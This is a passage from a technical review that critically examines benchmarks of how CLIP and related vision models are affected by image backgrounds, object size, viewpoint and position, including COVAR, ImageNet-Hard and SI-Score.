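Agarwal and colleagues don't say explicitly whether the two background figures are shares of errors or of all pictures. The 60.4% must be a share of errors, because the model misclassified less than half of the pictures in either group. The background figures appear in the same chart of error sources, so they are probably shares of errors too. In that case, background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the common pictures (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of the counter pictures, which accounts for 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates. If the figures are shares of all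 pictures, background-driven errors account for 1.0 point. Either way, CCI attributes no more than a tenth of the gap to the background, compared with the two fifths that disappeared in OCCAM's test with a larger model.

CCI probably gives too low a figure, because a heatmap shows what contributed to an answer and not what would have changed it. The following invented similarities illustrate the difference for a water snake lying on grass:

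| Class name | From the snake | From the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water snake (correct) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Garter snake | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The model answers "garter snake". The heatmap for this answer assigns 87% of the similarity to the snake (0.20 of 0.23), and the two species look alike, so CCI would count the error as a confusion between similar classes. But the snake contributes more to "water snake", the correct answer, and the grass causes the error. If the grass were replaced by water that contributed 0.03 to "water snake" and 0.01 to "garter snake", the model would classify the same snake correctly, by 0.24 to 0.21.

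CounterAnimal's results suggest that such cases are common among snakes. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognizes 82% of water snakes in water and 14% on the ground. For garter snakes, the figures are 62% on grass and 22% on bare earth. Habitat is most useful as a clue when species look alike, as these do, so the same error can be due to both the similarity between species and a misleading background.

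A model can also make an error because a helpful background is missing. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel, a streamside bird, that CLIP recognized mainly from the surrounding water. If the same bird stands on dry ground, the model has to identify it by its appearance and may mistake it for a similar bird. The heatmap will then highlight the bird, and CCI will not count the error as background-driven, even though the model's earlier correct answer depended on the background.

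The masks add a smaller source of error. The segmentation model's targets were the named animal and "foreground objects" in general, so that distracting objects would count as foreground. But CounterAnimal's counter background for dung beetles is a human hand, which the mask may well have included as foreground.

A heatmap of the difference between the image's similarity to the chosen class and its similarity to the correct class would come closer to showing the cause of an error. In the snake example, it would highlight the grass. This would still be an estimate, because the picture shows the snake in only one setting.

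The finding about similar species is still informative, and it agrees with a separate result from Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 ranked the correct name first for only 73% of the common pictures and 57% of the counter pictures, but the name was among its five best guesses for 95% and 88%. In most of its errors, therefore, the correct name was among the next four guesses, and small differences in the picture can decide which name comes first.

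CounterAnimal's pictures of an animal against different backgrounds often differ in pose too. Flamingos in the sky are usually flying with their necks and legs stretched out, while those in water are standing. Vultures spread their wings in the sky and fold them in a tree. Agarwal and colleagues mention the flamingos' poses as a possible reason for CLIP's errors, and built a second dataset, COVAR, to vary such factors separately. Because an animal's surroundings and pose change together in wildlife photographs, sorting CounterAnimal's pictures by background cannot fully separate the two.

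## Changing background, size and viewpoint one at a time

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of background, pose and size in two ways. Some label the factors that vary in existing photographs and compare accuracy between labels. This keeps the pictures real, but the factors still vary together. Others edit a photograph so that only one factor changes, though the editing software can introduce flaws.

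### Labeling the factors in ImageNet

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, labeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. An unusual pose or color is hard to judge from one image alone, so trained annotators compared each image with three typical ones of the same class, chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them correctly with the highest confidence. The annotators marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, color, size, lighting and partial blocking by another object, and briefly explained their choice.

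To find a model's weaknesses, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared its error rate on the pictures with a given factor to its overall error rate:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

For example, a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy had error ratios slightly above 2 for pictures with unusual textures, blocked objects or unusual subcategories such as rare breeds. It therefore got only about two thirds of those pictures right.

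The team tested 2,200 models, and most had the same weaknesses regardless of design. Labeling errors in ImageNet may be partly responsible. When the team compared the original labels with corrected ones, the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models were least accurate.

### CLIP models on ten factors

Tu and colleagues used these labels to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet models. For each of the ten factors with enough pictures, they tested for effective robustness, meaning whether a model did better on those pictures than expected from its overall accuracy.

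| Zero-shot CLIP compared with other models | Factors |
|---|---|
| Better than expected | Subcategory, smaller object, larger object, color, shape, texture |
| Worse than expected | Pose, partial view |
| About the same | Background |

They don't place the tenth factor, pattern, in any of these groups.

The count of six to two does not show a general advantage for CLIP. A model's expected accuracy comes from its overall accuracy on the same pictures, so its gains and losses have to balance. If two models both recognize 70% of all the pictures and one is better on small objects, it must be worse on some of the others. CLIP's advantage on small objects is also only relative, because every model was less accurate on them than on ImageNet as a whole.

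The result for background is weak evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models rely on backgrounds equally. Two photographs rarely share a background, so annotators ticked this factor for about 80% of the pictures. Suppose a model recognizes 69% of the ticked pictures and 74% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 70%, only one point higher than its accuracy on the ticked pictures, although the two groups differ by five points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also used the annotators' explanations to pick one main factor per picture, and counting only that factor avoids most of this problem. Tu and colleagues don't state whether they used the main factor or every tick. In either case, a background that was marked as different may not be misleading.

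CLIP's weakness on pose may partly be a weakness on location. Annotators had a single box, "pose / positioning", for both an unusual posture and an unusual place in the frame, so the labels don't show which one applied. "Partial view", the other factor on which CLIP did worse than expected, can also involve location because it covers objects that are only partly in the picture.

Models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better on backgrounds and poses. The background result agrees with CounterAnimal, where OpenAI's models had slightly smaller drops in accuracy than LAION-2B models of the same size. Models trained on different amounts of LAION data followed the same trend, and changing the prompts altered overall accuracy but not a model's strengths and weaknesses.

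After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP models were better than zero-shot ones on patterns and partial views but worse on textures and larger objects. A separate test with edited pictures may help explain the loss on textures. Each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the ViT-B/32 CLIP model named one of the two objects, it chose the one that matched the shape 57.5% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 40.1%, while fine-tuning with a contrastive loss lowered it only to 56.1%. A model that relies more on texture will have more trouble when the texture is unusual.

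### Generated pictures and the comparison with LLaVA

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) controls what its pictures contain by generating them with Stable Diffusion. It combines 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". OpenAI's ViT-L/14 recognized 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures, so an odd background or material alone rarely caused it to fail.

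The team then kept only the pictures that three CLIP models and an ImageNet ResNet-50 had all misclassified. After people had checked them, 4,835 remained, most with unusual backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 21.9% on these pictures, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet. The low score shows that CLIP models share many of their mistakes, but not how often backgrounds cause them, because the selection discarded the large majority of pictures, which at least one of the four models got right. The generator also drew a new object for each prompt, so the object changed along with the background.

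Zhang and colleagues reported much higher scores for chatbots that accept images, including 72.0% for LLaVA-1.5. But the chatbots had only two names to choose from, the correct one and the wrong one that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had ranked highest. Guessing would give 50%, and the original LLaVA scored 49.7%.

Tu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving CLIP and LLaVA the same four names for each picture. The three wrong names were those that a chosen model ranked as most likely. Both kinds of system used the same image encoders, either OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels or a SigLIP model. The table shows accuracy on the pictures with unusual backgrounds, for LLaVA versions built on the language model Vicuna.

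| Wrong names chosen by | CLIP alone | LLaVA with CLIP | SigLIP alone | LLaVA with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14% | 57% | 69% | 59% |
| SigLIP | 23% | 57% | 65% | 59% |

Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model helps where CLIP matches images and text poorly. But CLIP scores below the 25% expected from guessing because this CLIP model was one of the four used to select the pictures. It was bound to do badly on them, and almost any other system would have looked better.

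SigLIP, which wasn't used in the selection, did better alone than as part of LLaVA with all three language models and on all three kinds of picture, even when the wrong names were SigLIP's own most likely mistakes. Adding a language model therefore doesn't make an encoder more robust in general. LLaVA's 57% shows that CLIP's encoder had captured enough information about many of these objects to identify them, although CLIP's own comparison of image and text embeddings failed.

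The same selection problem affects a test by Rubinstein and colleagues. When they cut out the object, enlarged it and placed it on gray, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the background pictures rose from 17.6% to 68.0%, or to 60.4% if they chose the region without using the true label. This model had also been used in selecting the pictures. When pictures are chosen because a model fails on them, almost any change will turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the gain probably overstates the harm done by the backgrounds.

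### How COVAR varies a photograph

COVAR, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues built after their criticism of CounterAnimal, starts from real photographs and doesn't select them by any model's mistakes. With help from GPT-4o, the team chose 33 varied ImageNet classes, from zebras and slugs to stoves and submarines, and took 50 photographs of each. An image-editing model called Emu2 then placed every object in 20 new settings, including a desert, a living room, a railway track and a crowded marketplace. This gave 33,000 pictures, and the team made 11 further versions of each:

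| Change | Versions | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller object | 4 | Generated more scenery around the picture, enlarging it up to 8 times, with the object in the center |
| New viewpoint | 2 | Used a 3D image generator to draw the object from other angles |
| Rotation | 1 | Turned the picture by up to 45 degrees |
| Mirror image | 1 | Swapped left and right |
| Upside down | 1 | Swapped top and bottom |
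| Crop | 1 | Kept the central 60% to 90% of the area and enlarged it |
| Translation | 1 | Shifted the picture by up to 20% of its width and height |

There are 12 × 33,000 = 396,000 images, including those with only a new background. Stable Diffusion filled in the empty borders left by rotation and translation.

Every version already has a generated background, so the changes are cumulative. The effect of shrinking the object, for example, is the difference in results between a picture with a new background and the same picture with a smaller object.

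### The effect of a new background

A ViT-B/16 CLIP model was on average 23.78 points less accurate on images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Its accuracy barely changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

The fall in accuracy could come from the new settings or from damage that Emu2 did to the objects. Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the object intact, and they write that this left the object unchanged. But an instruction to a generative model doesn't guarantee that, and they report no test of it. A simple control would be to replace the lake in a picture of a swan with a different lake. Any fall in accuracy would then come from the editing, because the new background would be as typical as the old one.

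The high accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered pictures shows that generated backgrounds aren't difficult in themselves, but editing may still have damaged the animals in the Emu2 pictures. Stable Diffusion drew its objects from their names and may have made them easy to recognize, whereas Emu2 had to preserve a particular animal from a photograph. The differences between classes could come from either the backgrounds or the editing. Recognizing a slug may depend more on the background than recognizing a warplane does, but editing may also spoil a slug's fine detail more easily.

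CLIP's wrong answers are better evidence that the background matters. Agarwal and colleagues combined its predictions for all the pictures with the same background, and found that it often labeled pictures with railway tracks as locomotives or bullet trains, whatever the object was. It also labeled a barn spider on a beach as a crab. Damage to the object alone would be unlikely to produce errors that fit the new background so well.

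Reporting the average fall to two decimal places overstates its precision. The 33,000 pictures come from only 1,650 photographs, and editing a photograph 20 times doesn't add new objects. The main limit is the number of classes. If the fall in accuracy varied between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible given the range above, the average over 33 classes would have a standard error of 20/√33, or about 3.5 points. Another set of 33 classes chosen in the same way could easily give an average of 17 or 30 points. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models classify the same pictures.

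### Smaller objects and new viewpoints

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. The table shows four of the models, including the least and most accurate.

| Pictures | ViT-B/32, OpenAI | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 47.9% | 62.2% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
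| + translation | 46.0% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| + rotation | 30.1% | 54.9% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| + upside down | 26.8% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 55.0% |
| + smaller object | 22.1% | 32.6% | 33.5% | 39.3% |
| + new viewpoint | 21.8% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 36.7% |

Shrinking the object or changing the viewpoint cuts accuracy roughly in half, even for the best model. Averaged over all 18 models, accuracy was 59.0% with only a new background, 31.1% with smaller objects and 29.7% with new viewpoints. New viewpoints gave lower accuracy than smaller objects for 12 of the models, although Agarwal and colleagues call smaller objects the hardest change.

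Part of the loss for small objects comes from missing detail. If "8 times" refers to the length of each side, the original picture ends up 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. The whole photograph then fits inside one 32-pixel patch of a ViT-B/32 model, and the object is even smaller. Many people would struggle to tell an alligator lizard from other lizards at that size. But higher input resolution made little difference. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gained 3.5 points on small objects when the resolution rose from 224 to 336 pixels, and a SigLIP 2 model lost 1.4 points when it rose from 384 to 512. These results don't rule out lost detail as the cause, because more pixels can help only if the edited pictures contain the extra detail.

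Shrinking an object also adds background, which can contain other objects. An African elephant beside a railway track was labelled a "freight car" once it was small. COVAR therefore doesn't separate the effect of a smaller object from that of a larger background.

Flaws in the generated scenery are a less likely explanation for the loss. Stable Diffusion has to fill 36% of the picture after a shift of 20% both across and down, yet translation hardly affected accuracy. This is only partial evidence, because the smallest objects are surrounded by far more generated scenery.

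There is no such check for viewpoints. To draw a stove from behind, the generator has to invent a side that the photograph doesn't show, and the result may not look much like a stove. The errors give some reason to suspect this. In about 33% of the DataComp ViT-L/14's errors on images with only a new background, the model focused on the object but chose a class that doesn't look similar. With a new viewpoint, the share was about 47%. Badly drawn objects would cause this increase, but real objects seen from strange angles might too.

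The labels in ImageNet-X, which describe real photographs, support weaker versions of both findings. All models did worse than their average on smaller objects, and CLIP did worse than expected on unusual poses. The kind of encoder may also affect how well a model handles new viewpoints. Tu and colleagues tested whether CLIP's encoders could match the same point on an object in two different views. Convolutional encoders did this better than vision transformers, especially when the views were far apart. All 18 models in the COVAR comparison are vision transformers. Convolutional CLIP models might do better on its new viewpoints, although matching points is a different task from naming objects.

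### How many errors come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the errors on COVAR with CCI, their heatmap method, as they had done for CounterAnimal. Smaller objects roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors for most models, while the other changes left it about the same. For the DataComp ViT-L/14, the figures work out as follows:

| Pictures | Errors, as a share of all pictures | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, as a share of all pictures |
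|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 37.8% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| + smaller object | 67.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% |
| + new viewpoint | 69.7% | 17.1% | 11.9% |

Background-driven errors make up about half of the errors added by shrinking the object (14.4 of 29.6 points), but only about a fifth of those added by a new viewpoint (6 of 31.9). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the background when the object is small.

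This is plausible, since a small object contributes fewer patches to the image embedding. But the sorting method may exaggerate the effect. It counts an error as background-driven if the heatmap overlaps more with the background than with the object. Overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. CCI can only highlight whole clusters of patches, and a tiny object may share a cluster with its surroundings.

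Suppose an image has 196 patches and the object covers 4 of them. If the highlighted cluster contains those 4 patches and 36 patches of grass, its overlap is 4/40 (10%) with the object and 36/196 (18%) with the background. The error so counts as background-driven, even if the 4 object patches had all the influence. This is less likely with a larger object.

The same problem could affect the comparison of patch sizes. With DataComp training, 50.7% of ViT-B/32's errors on small objects were background-driven, compared with 30.5% for ViT-B/16. Agarwal and colleagues infer that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background. But larger patches also make the heatmap coarser, which makes it harder to separate a small object from its surroundings.

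In pictures where only the background is new, the method seems to err in the other direction, counting too few errors as background-driven. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 52.2% of these pictures correctly. If the average fall of 23.78 points is for this model, it classified about 76% of the original photographs correctly. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of its errors on the edited pictures and 9.1% of its errors on ImageNet as a whole. If the ImageNet share also holds for these 33 classes, background-driven errors rose from about 2.2% to 7.5% of all pictures. This rise accounts for only about 5 of the 24 points of lost accuracy, although Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background.

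Either Emu2 damaged many of the objects, or CCI misses most of the errors that a new background causes. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because CCI misses errors caused by the lack of a helpful background, as when the water ouzel is shown away from its stream.

The other automatic steps are hard to judge. The masks that separate object from background closely match hand-drawn ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an average overlap of 0.93, but that test didn't include edited pictures or very small objects. GPT-4o decided which wrong classes looked similar to the right ones, and Agarwal and colleagues report no comparison of its choices with human judgments. The accuracies don't depend on any of these steps, so they are more reliable than the other COVAR results.

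### How far the objects moved

Translation had very little effect on accuracy. No model lost more than 2.0 points, and the average loss over all 18 was 0.6 points. Five models did slightly better on the shifted pictures. Even so, CLIP may not recognize objects equally well everywhere in the image.

The shifts were too small to show that. At 224 pixels, the maximum shift of 20% is 45 pixels, or about three patches in a ViT-L/14. A centered object half as wide as the picture would then span 45% to 95% of the width, so it would still be completely inside the frame and cover part of the middle. Many of the shifts were smaller. CLIP models were also trained on random crops, which move objects by similar amounts.

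COVAR shifts large objects and shrinks centered ones, but never does both to the same picture. A small object near the edge contributes few patches and has a lot of scenery around it, so the small loss from translation may not apply there.

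## Moving a single object around the image

Photographers usually place their subject near the middle of the picture, a habit called photographer's bias. Chew and colleagues, whose GRID test measures how well CLIP recognizes objects in different positions, cite this habit as one reason people tend to look at the center of a scene first. A model tested on pictures with centered subjects rarely has to recognize anything near the edge, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it could.

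Preprocessing strengthens the bias. Most image encoders take a square input, usually made by shrinking the photograph and keeping the central square. If the square is as tall as the picture, a 640 × 480 photograph loses a quarter of its width. The standard procedure for ImageNet classifiers removes more. It resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224 (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *ImageNet-Hard*). The same photograph then loses about a third of its width and an eighth of its height, or 43% of its area. A phone photograph with sides in the ratio 9:16, a common shape in ObjectNet, loses half its length.

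An object near the edge may therefore be missing from the input altogether. If the model then answers incorrectly, the answer counts as an error even though the model had no chance to recognize the object.

### Choosing the best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues studied how much the framing of a picture affects its classification. They tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, two ResNets and a ViT-B/32) and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size, they cut out nine 224 × 224-pixel squares, centered on the cells of a 3 × 3 grid, and added padding where the picture was too small. This gave 324 versions of each picture, ranging from a thumbnail surrounded by padding to a close-up of a small detail.

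A picture counted as correct if the model gave the right label for at least one version of it. The table compares this score with ordinary accuracy on a single central crop.

| Model | ImageNet, one crop | ImageNet, best of 324 | ImageNet-A, one crop | ImageNet-A, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 97.2% | 9.6% | 78.0% |
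| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 96.8% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

With the best crop, even AlexNet reaches 90% on ImageNet, and the other five models reach 95% to 97%. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from learning which part of an image to use, rather than from describing its contents better.

The best-crop scores overstate what the models can do, because picking the best crop requires the true label. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a Siberian husky "malamute" in 300 of the 324 versions and "Siberian husky" in the other 24. The best-crop score counts the photograph as correct, but a system in real use would not have the true label it needs to pick one of those 24.

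With so many attempts, some successes are also due to luck. Guessing 324 different classes out of ImageNet's 1,000 would include the right one 32.4% of the time. On ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes, such guessing would always succeed. (If guesses could repeat, the figures would be about 28% and 80%.) To address this, Taesiri and colleagues reduce the 324 crops to the 36 most useful ones. Guessing would then succeed 3.6% of the time on ImageNet, while AlexNet still reaches 85% and CLIP 94%.

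That answer is only partly convincing. The team used the true labels of the same pictures to find the 36 crops, and a model's wrong answers aren't spread evenly over 1,000 classes. A model that gives similar scores to three breeds of sled dog may need only a few changes of framing to pick the right one. CLIP's answers do change easily. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) reports that when ten random crops were taken from each picture, each keeping 90% to 100% of the width, CLIP gave all ten the same label for only about 60% of the pictures.

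Another experiment by Taesiri and colleagues shows how easily a picture counts as correct under this scoring. They masked the main objects in ImageNet pictures, leaving only the background, and 45% of the pictures still counted as correct with the best crop. Some backgrounds do reveal the class, as a snowy road does for a snowplow, but if pictures can count as correct with their main objects hidden, the score doesn't measure object recognition alone.

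The team also tried a method that needs no labels, averaging a model's probabilities over many enlarged crops. The effect on ImageNet accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.6 points for ViT-B/32 to a loss of 0.6 points for CLIP, whereas picking the best crop had added more than 20 points for every model. A model therefore often gives the right answer for at least one crop, but simple averaging achieves little of the possible gain.

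### Where the objects are in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

Taesiri and colleagues then scored each of the nine grid positions separately, still allowing the best size at each position. For a ResNet-50, the center scored about 25 points higher than the worst position on ImageNet-A and 23 points higher on ObjectNet. On the other sets, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

These gaps depend more on the images than on the model, because a model will usually misclassify a crop that leaves out the object, wherever the crop comes from. They show that most objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are near the middle and don't fill the frame. The gap on ImageNet may be small just because its objects are large enough to appear in most crops, so it doesn't show that they are spread evenly.

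Zooming in on the middle should therefore help on these two sets, and it did for ImageNet-trained models. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. Selection accounts for part of this rise, since the pictures in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. But the ImageNet-trained models also improved on ObjectNet, whose pictures were not chosen based on a model's mistakes.

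CLIP's accuracy, however, fell on both sets when the team zoomed in or out from the standard size. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already focuses on the relevant part of a picture, so cropping adds nothing, and that it needs some of the surroundings to recognize an object. The loss of parts of large objects may also contribute, since the crop at the strongest zoom is only half as long as the image's shorter side. This harms every model, but CLIP had fewer errors for zooming to correct to offset the harm.

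### ImageNet-Hard

In the same study, the researchers built a new test set, ImageNet-Hard, from pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 versions. The pictures came from ImageNet, its five variants and a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise, fog and similar damage. After Taesiri and colleagues removed unusable pictures and doubtful labels, they had 10,980 pictures for models to sort into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong or debatable.

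| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (used for the selection) | 1.86% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 2.02% |
| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.93% |
| ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-L2 at 800 pixels | 39.00% |

OpenAI's CLIP comes last because the test was built from pictures it misclassified, so AlexNet's higher score doesn't make it the better classifier. CLIP's score isn't exactly zero, presumably because its usual preprocessing differs slightly from all 324 crops. The OpenCLIP models, which other groups trained with CLIP's method, give a fairer indication of how hard the pictures are for contrastive models. Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 of them, and all scored below 16%.

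There is little evidence about newer models. In November 2025, HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Imagenet Hard* still listed only two results, the 39.00% for EfficientNet-L2 and the 2.02% for CLIP at 336 pixels.

ImageNet-Hard grew out of a study of framing, but it contains only pictures for which no position or size helped. Their difficulty must therefore have other causes, so ImageNet-Hard doesn't test whether CLIP handles different positions well. Taesiri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare EfficientNet-L2's wrong answers with the correct labels. It classified 39% of the errors as confusions between related classes, such as two species of fish, and 61% as confusions between unrelated ones, such as a llama and a plectrum.

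Crops are also a poor way to study position in general. Moving or enlarging the crop changes the object's size, the amount of background and how much of the object is visible, all at once. A cleaner test changes only the object's position, keeping its size and the background fixed.

### SI-Score

Google researchers first described one such test, SI-Score, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) used it in *SI-SCORE* to compare CLIP with other models. The dataset contains 614 objects from 62 ImageNet classes, cut out of real photographs, and 867 backgrounds, mostly nature scenes without a prominent object. The researchers left out objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the original photograph.

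For the location test, they pasted each object upright onto its backgrounds at 20% of the image area and moved its center over an edge-to-edge grid of 21 × 21 positions. This produced 479,184 images, or nearly 1,100 per position. Two further sets vary the object's size and its rotation.

Yung and colleagues give a model's accuracy at each position p as a share of its accuracy at its best position:

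$$r(p)=\frac{\text{acc}(p)}{\max_q\,\text{acc}(q)}$$

By this measure, CLIP was slightly more robust to position than a standard ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points higher. Yung and colleagues found this surprising because robustness usually rises with ImageNet accuracy.

Relative accuracy makes it possible to compare the shape of two models' performance across the picture, but it hides how good each model is. Here is an invented example:

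| Position | Model A, accuracy | Model A, relative | Model B, accuracy | Model B, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 80% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Edge | 64% | 80% | 36% | 90% |
| Corner | 48% | 60% | 30% | 75% |

Model B looks more robust at the edge and in the corner, but it recognizes fewer objects than model A at every position. A program that guessed at random would get the best possible score on this measure, 100% everywhere.

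To avoid this problem, Yung and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks in pairs with similar ImageNet accuracy. They couldn't do this for CLIP, because the small models OpenAI had released by then were much less accurate on ImageNet than the others. The result therefore doesn't show whether CLIP recognized more or fewer of the objects near the edge than the ResNet-50 did. ImageNet accuracy doesn't settle this either, since the ResNet-50 may lose more accuracy than CLIP when the objects are pasted cut-outs.

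A second complication is that the frame cuts off part of any object near the edge. An object centered on a corner has only about a quarter of its area inside the frame. If a cut-out fills a square with 20% of the image area, each side of the square is about 45% as long as the picture's. The whole square fits inside the frame only at the inner 11 × 11 positions, or 121 of the 441. At the other 320, the frame cuts off part of the square, often a large part.

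The lower accuracy near the edge may come from the object's position or from parts of the object being cut off. In COVAR, where shifts usually left most of the object in view, CLIP models lost only 0.6 points on average, so missing parts could account for much of the loss in SI-Score. Comparing models on only the 121 inner positions would remove this problem but would leave out the edge of the picture. Pasting also changes the object's immediate surroundings. For example, an elephant pasted near the top of a landscape may end up in the sky.

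CLIP's small advantage may come from its larger training set, which had about 300 times as many images as the ResNet-50's. The original SI-Score paper found that models trained on larger datasets were less sensitive to an object's position, and that their accuracy improved more in the outer regions of the image than near the center.

Among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, vision transformers had much higher relative accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks. Yung and colleagues suggest that padding may be responsible. Unlike vision transformers, convolutional networks surround the picture with zeros so that their filters can process the border. To check whether a transformer's accuracy depends on how an object lines up with the grid of patches, the team repeated the test with 56 × 56 positions, which gives several positions within each patch, and found no such pattern. A ResNet-50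 that rescaled its internal values with group normalization handled changes of position better than one that used the more common batch normalization.

### Moving strips of a picture

A later paper, *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (Wu and Albreiki, November 2025), reached a less favorable conclusion about contrastive models. Wu and Albreiki divided each picture into seven segments, apparently horizontal strips. They kept one strip, covered the rest with the average color of CLIP's training images, and moved the strip through all seven positions. Because the strip's content stayed the same, any change in accuracy had to come from its position.

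Before moving anything, they tested each strip in its original place. The middle strips were the most useful for finding the right caption, and strips closer to the top or bottom were less useful. Photographer's bias would produce this pattern. If the models had learned that the middle matters most, they should also do best when a strip is moved to the middle.

Wu and Albreiki used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short captions, to measure how often a correct caption was among the model's ten best matches for the altered picture. CLIP models tended to do best with the strip in the first or last position, and SigLIP did best mainly with it in the first. The same pattern appeared in CLIP's convolutional ResNet-50 version, so it isn't specific to transformers.

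Wu and Albreiki measured the size of the effect with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a strip's accuracy across the seven positions divided by its average accuracy. For example, if the average accuracy is 20%, a coefficient of 0.15 means a typical deviation of 3 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the average of their coefficients for the seven strips.

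| Model | Least affected strip | Most affected strip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| SigLIP Base | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Position affects ViT-B/32 about twice as much as ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches but is otherwise similar. The larger ViT-L/14 is more sensitive to position than ViT-B/16, so a bigger model isn't necessarily less sensitive. Like relative accuracy in SI-Score, the coefficient depends on average accuracy. A model that rarely finds the right caption can have a high coefficient even if its accuracy varies by only a point or two.

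Wu and Albreiki also conclude that higher resolution reduces the effect, because the coefficient was lower at 336 pixels for five of the seven strips. Their figures show a lower coefficient for only four, and nearly all of the improvement comes from two of those, so the evidence that higher resolution helps is weak.

Their most important comparison used ImageNet classification instead of captions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was about equally accurate wherever the strip was, while CLIP's ResNet-50 again did better when it was at the beginning or the end. Wu and Albreiki infer that training on image-text pairs causes or amplifies the effect.

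However, the two ResNets differ in design as well as training. A standard ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions in the last step, while CLIP's version uses attention pooling, which can give some positions more weight than others. This difference alone could make one network sensitive to position and the other not. A comparison of two ViT-B/16 encoders is more informative because their designs are more alike. CLIP's ViT-B/16 showed a much stronger position effect than one trained only on ImageNet. This supports the view that CLIP's training contributes to the effect, although the two models also learned from very different images.

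The comparison between CLIP and SigLIP has a similar weakness. Wu and Albreiki attribute the different patterns to the loss function, but the models also pool patch tokens differently and were trained on different data.

The text encoders also showed a position effect, with content at the beginning of a caption having the most influence. Training a model on captions with the sentences in random order weakened this preference but did not eliminate it. There was no corresponding training experiment with pictures, so the cause of the image encoder's preference remains uncertain.

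### Why the two tests disagree

CLIP appears slightly more robust to object position than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on SI-Score, but less robust in the test with strips. Both results can be correct because the tests change different things.

The most important difference between the two tests is probably how they treat the edges. SI-Score cuts off part of an object near the edge, while a strip stays complete in every position. If position itself doesn't affect a ResNet-50 but incomplete objects reduce its accuracy, its accuracy would fall toward the edges in SI-Score and stay level in the strip test, which would fit both results. CLIP might be better at recognizing incomplete objects, or its bias toward the top and bottom of the image might offset some of the loss there. Tu and colleagues' finding that CLIP did worse than expected on partial views is some evidence against the first possibility,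 but they compared CLIP with ImageNet models of the same overall accuracy and used whole photographs.

The strips also move in only one direction. If they run across the full width, a strip at the top still includes the middle columns of the picture, so the test can't measure a difference between left and right or between the center and the corners. SI-Score covers both directions.

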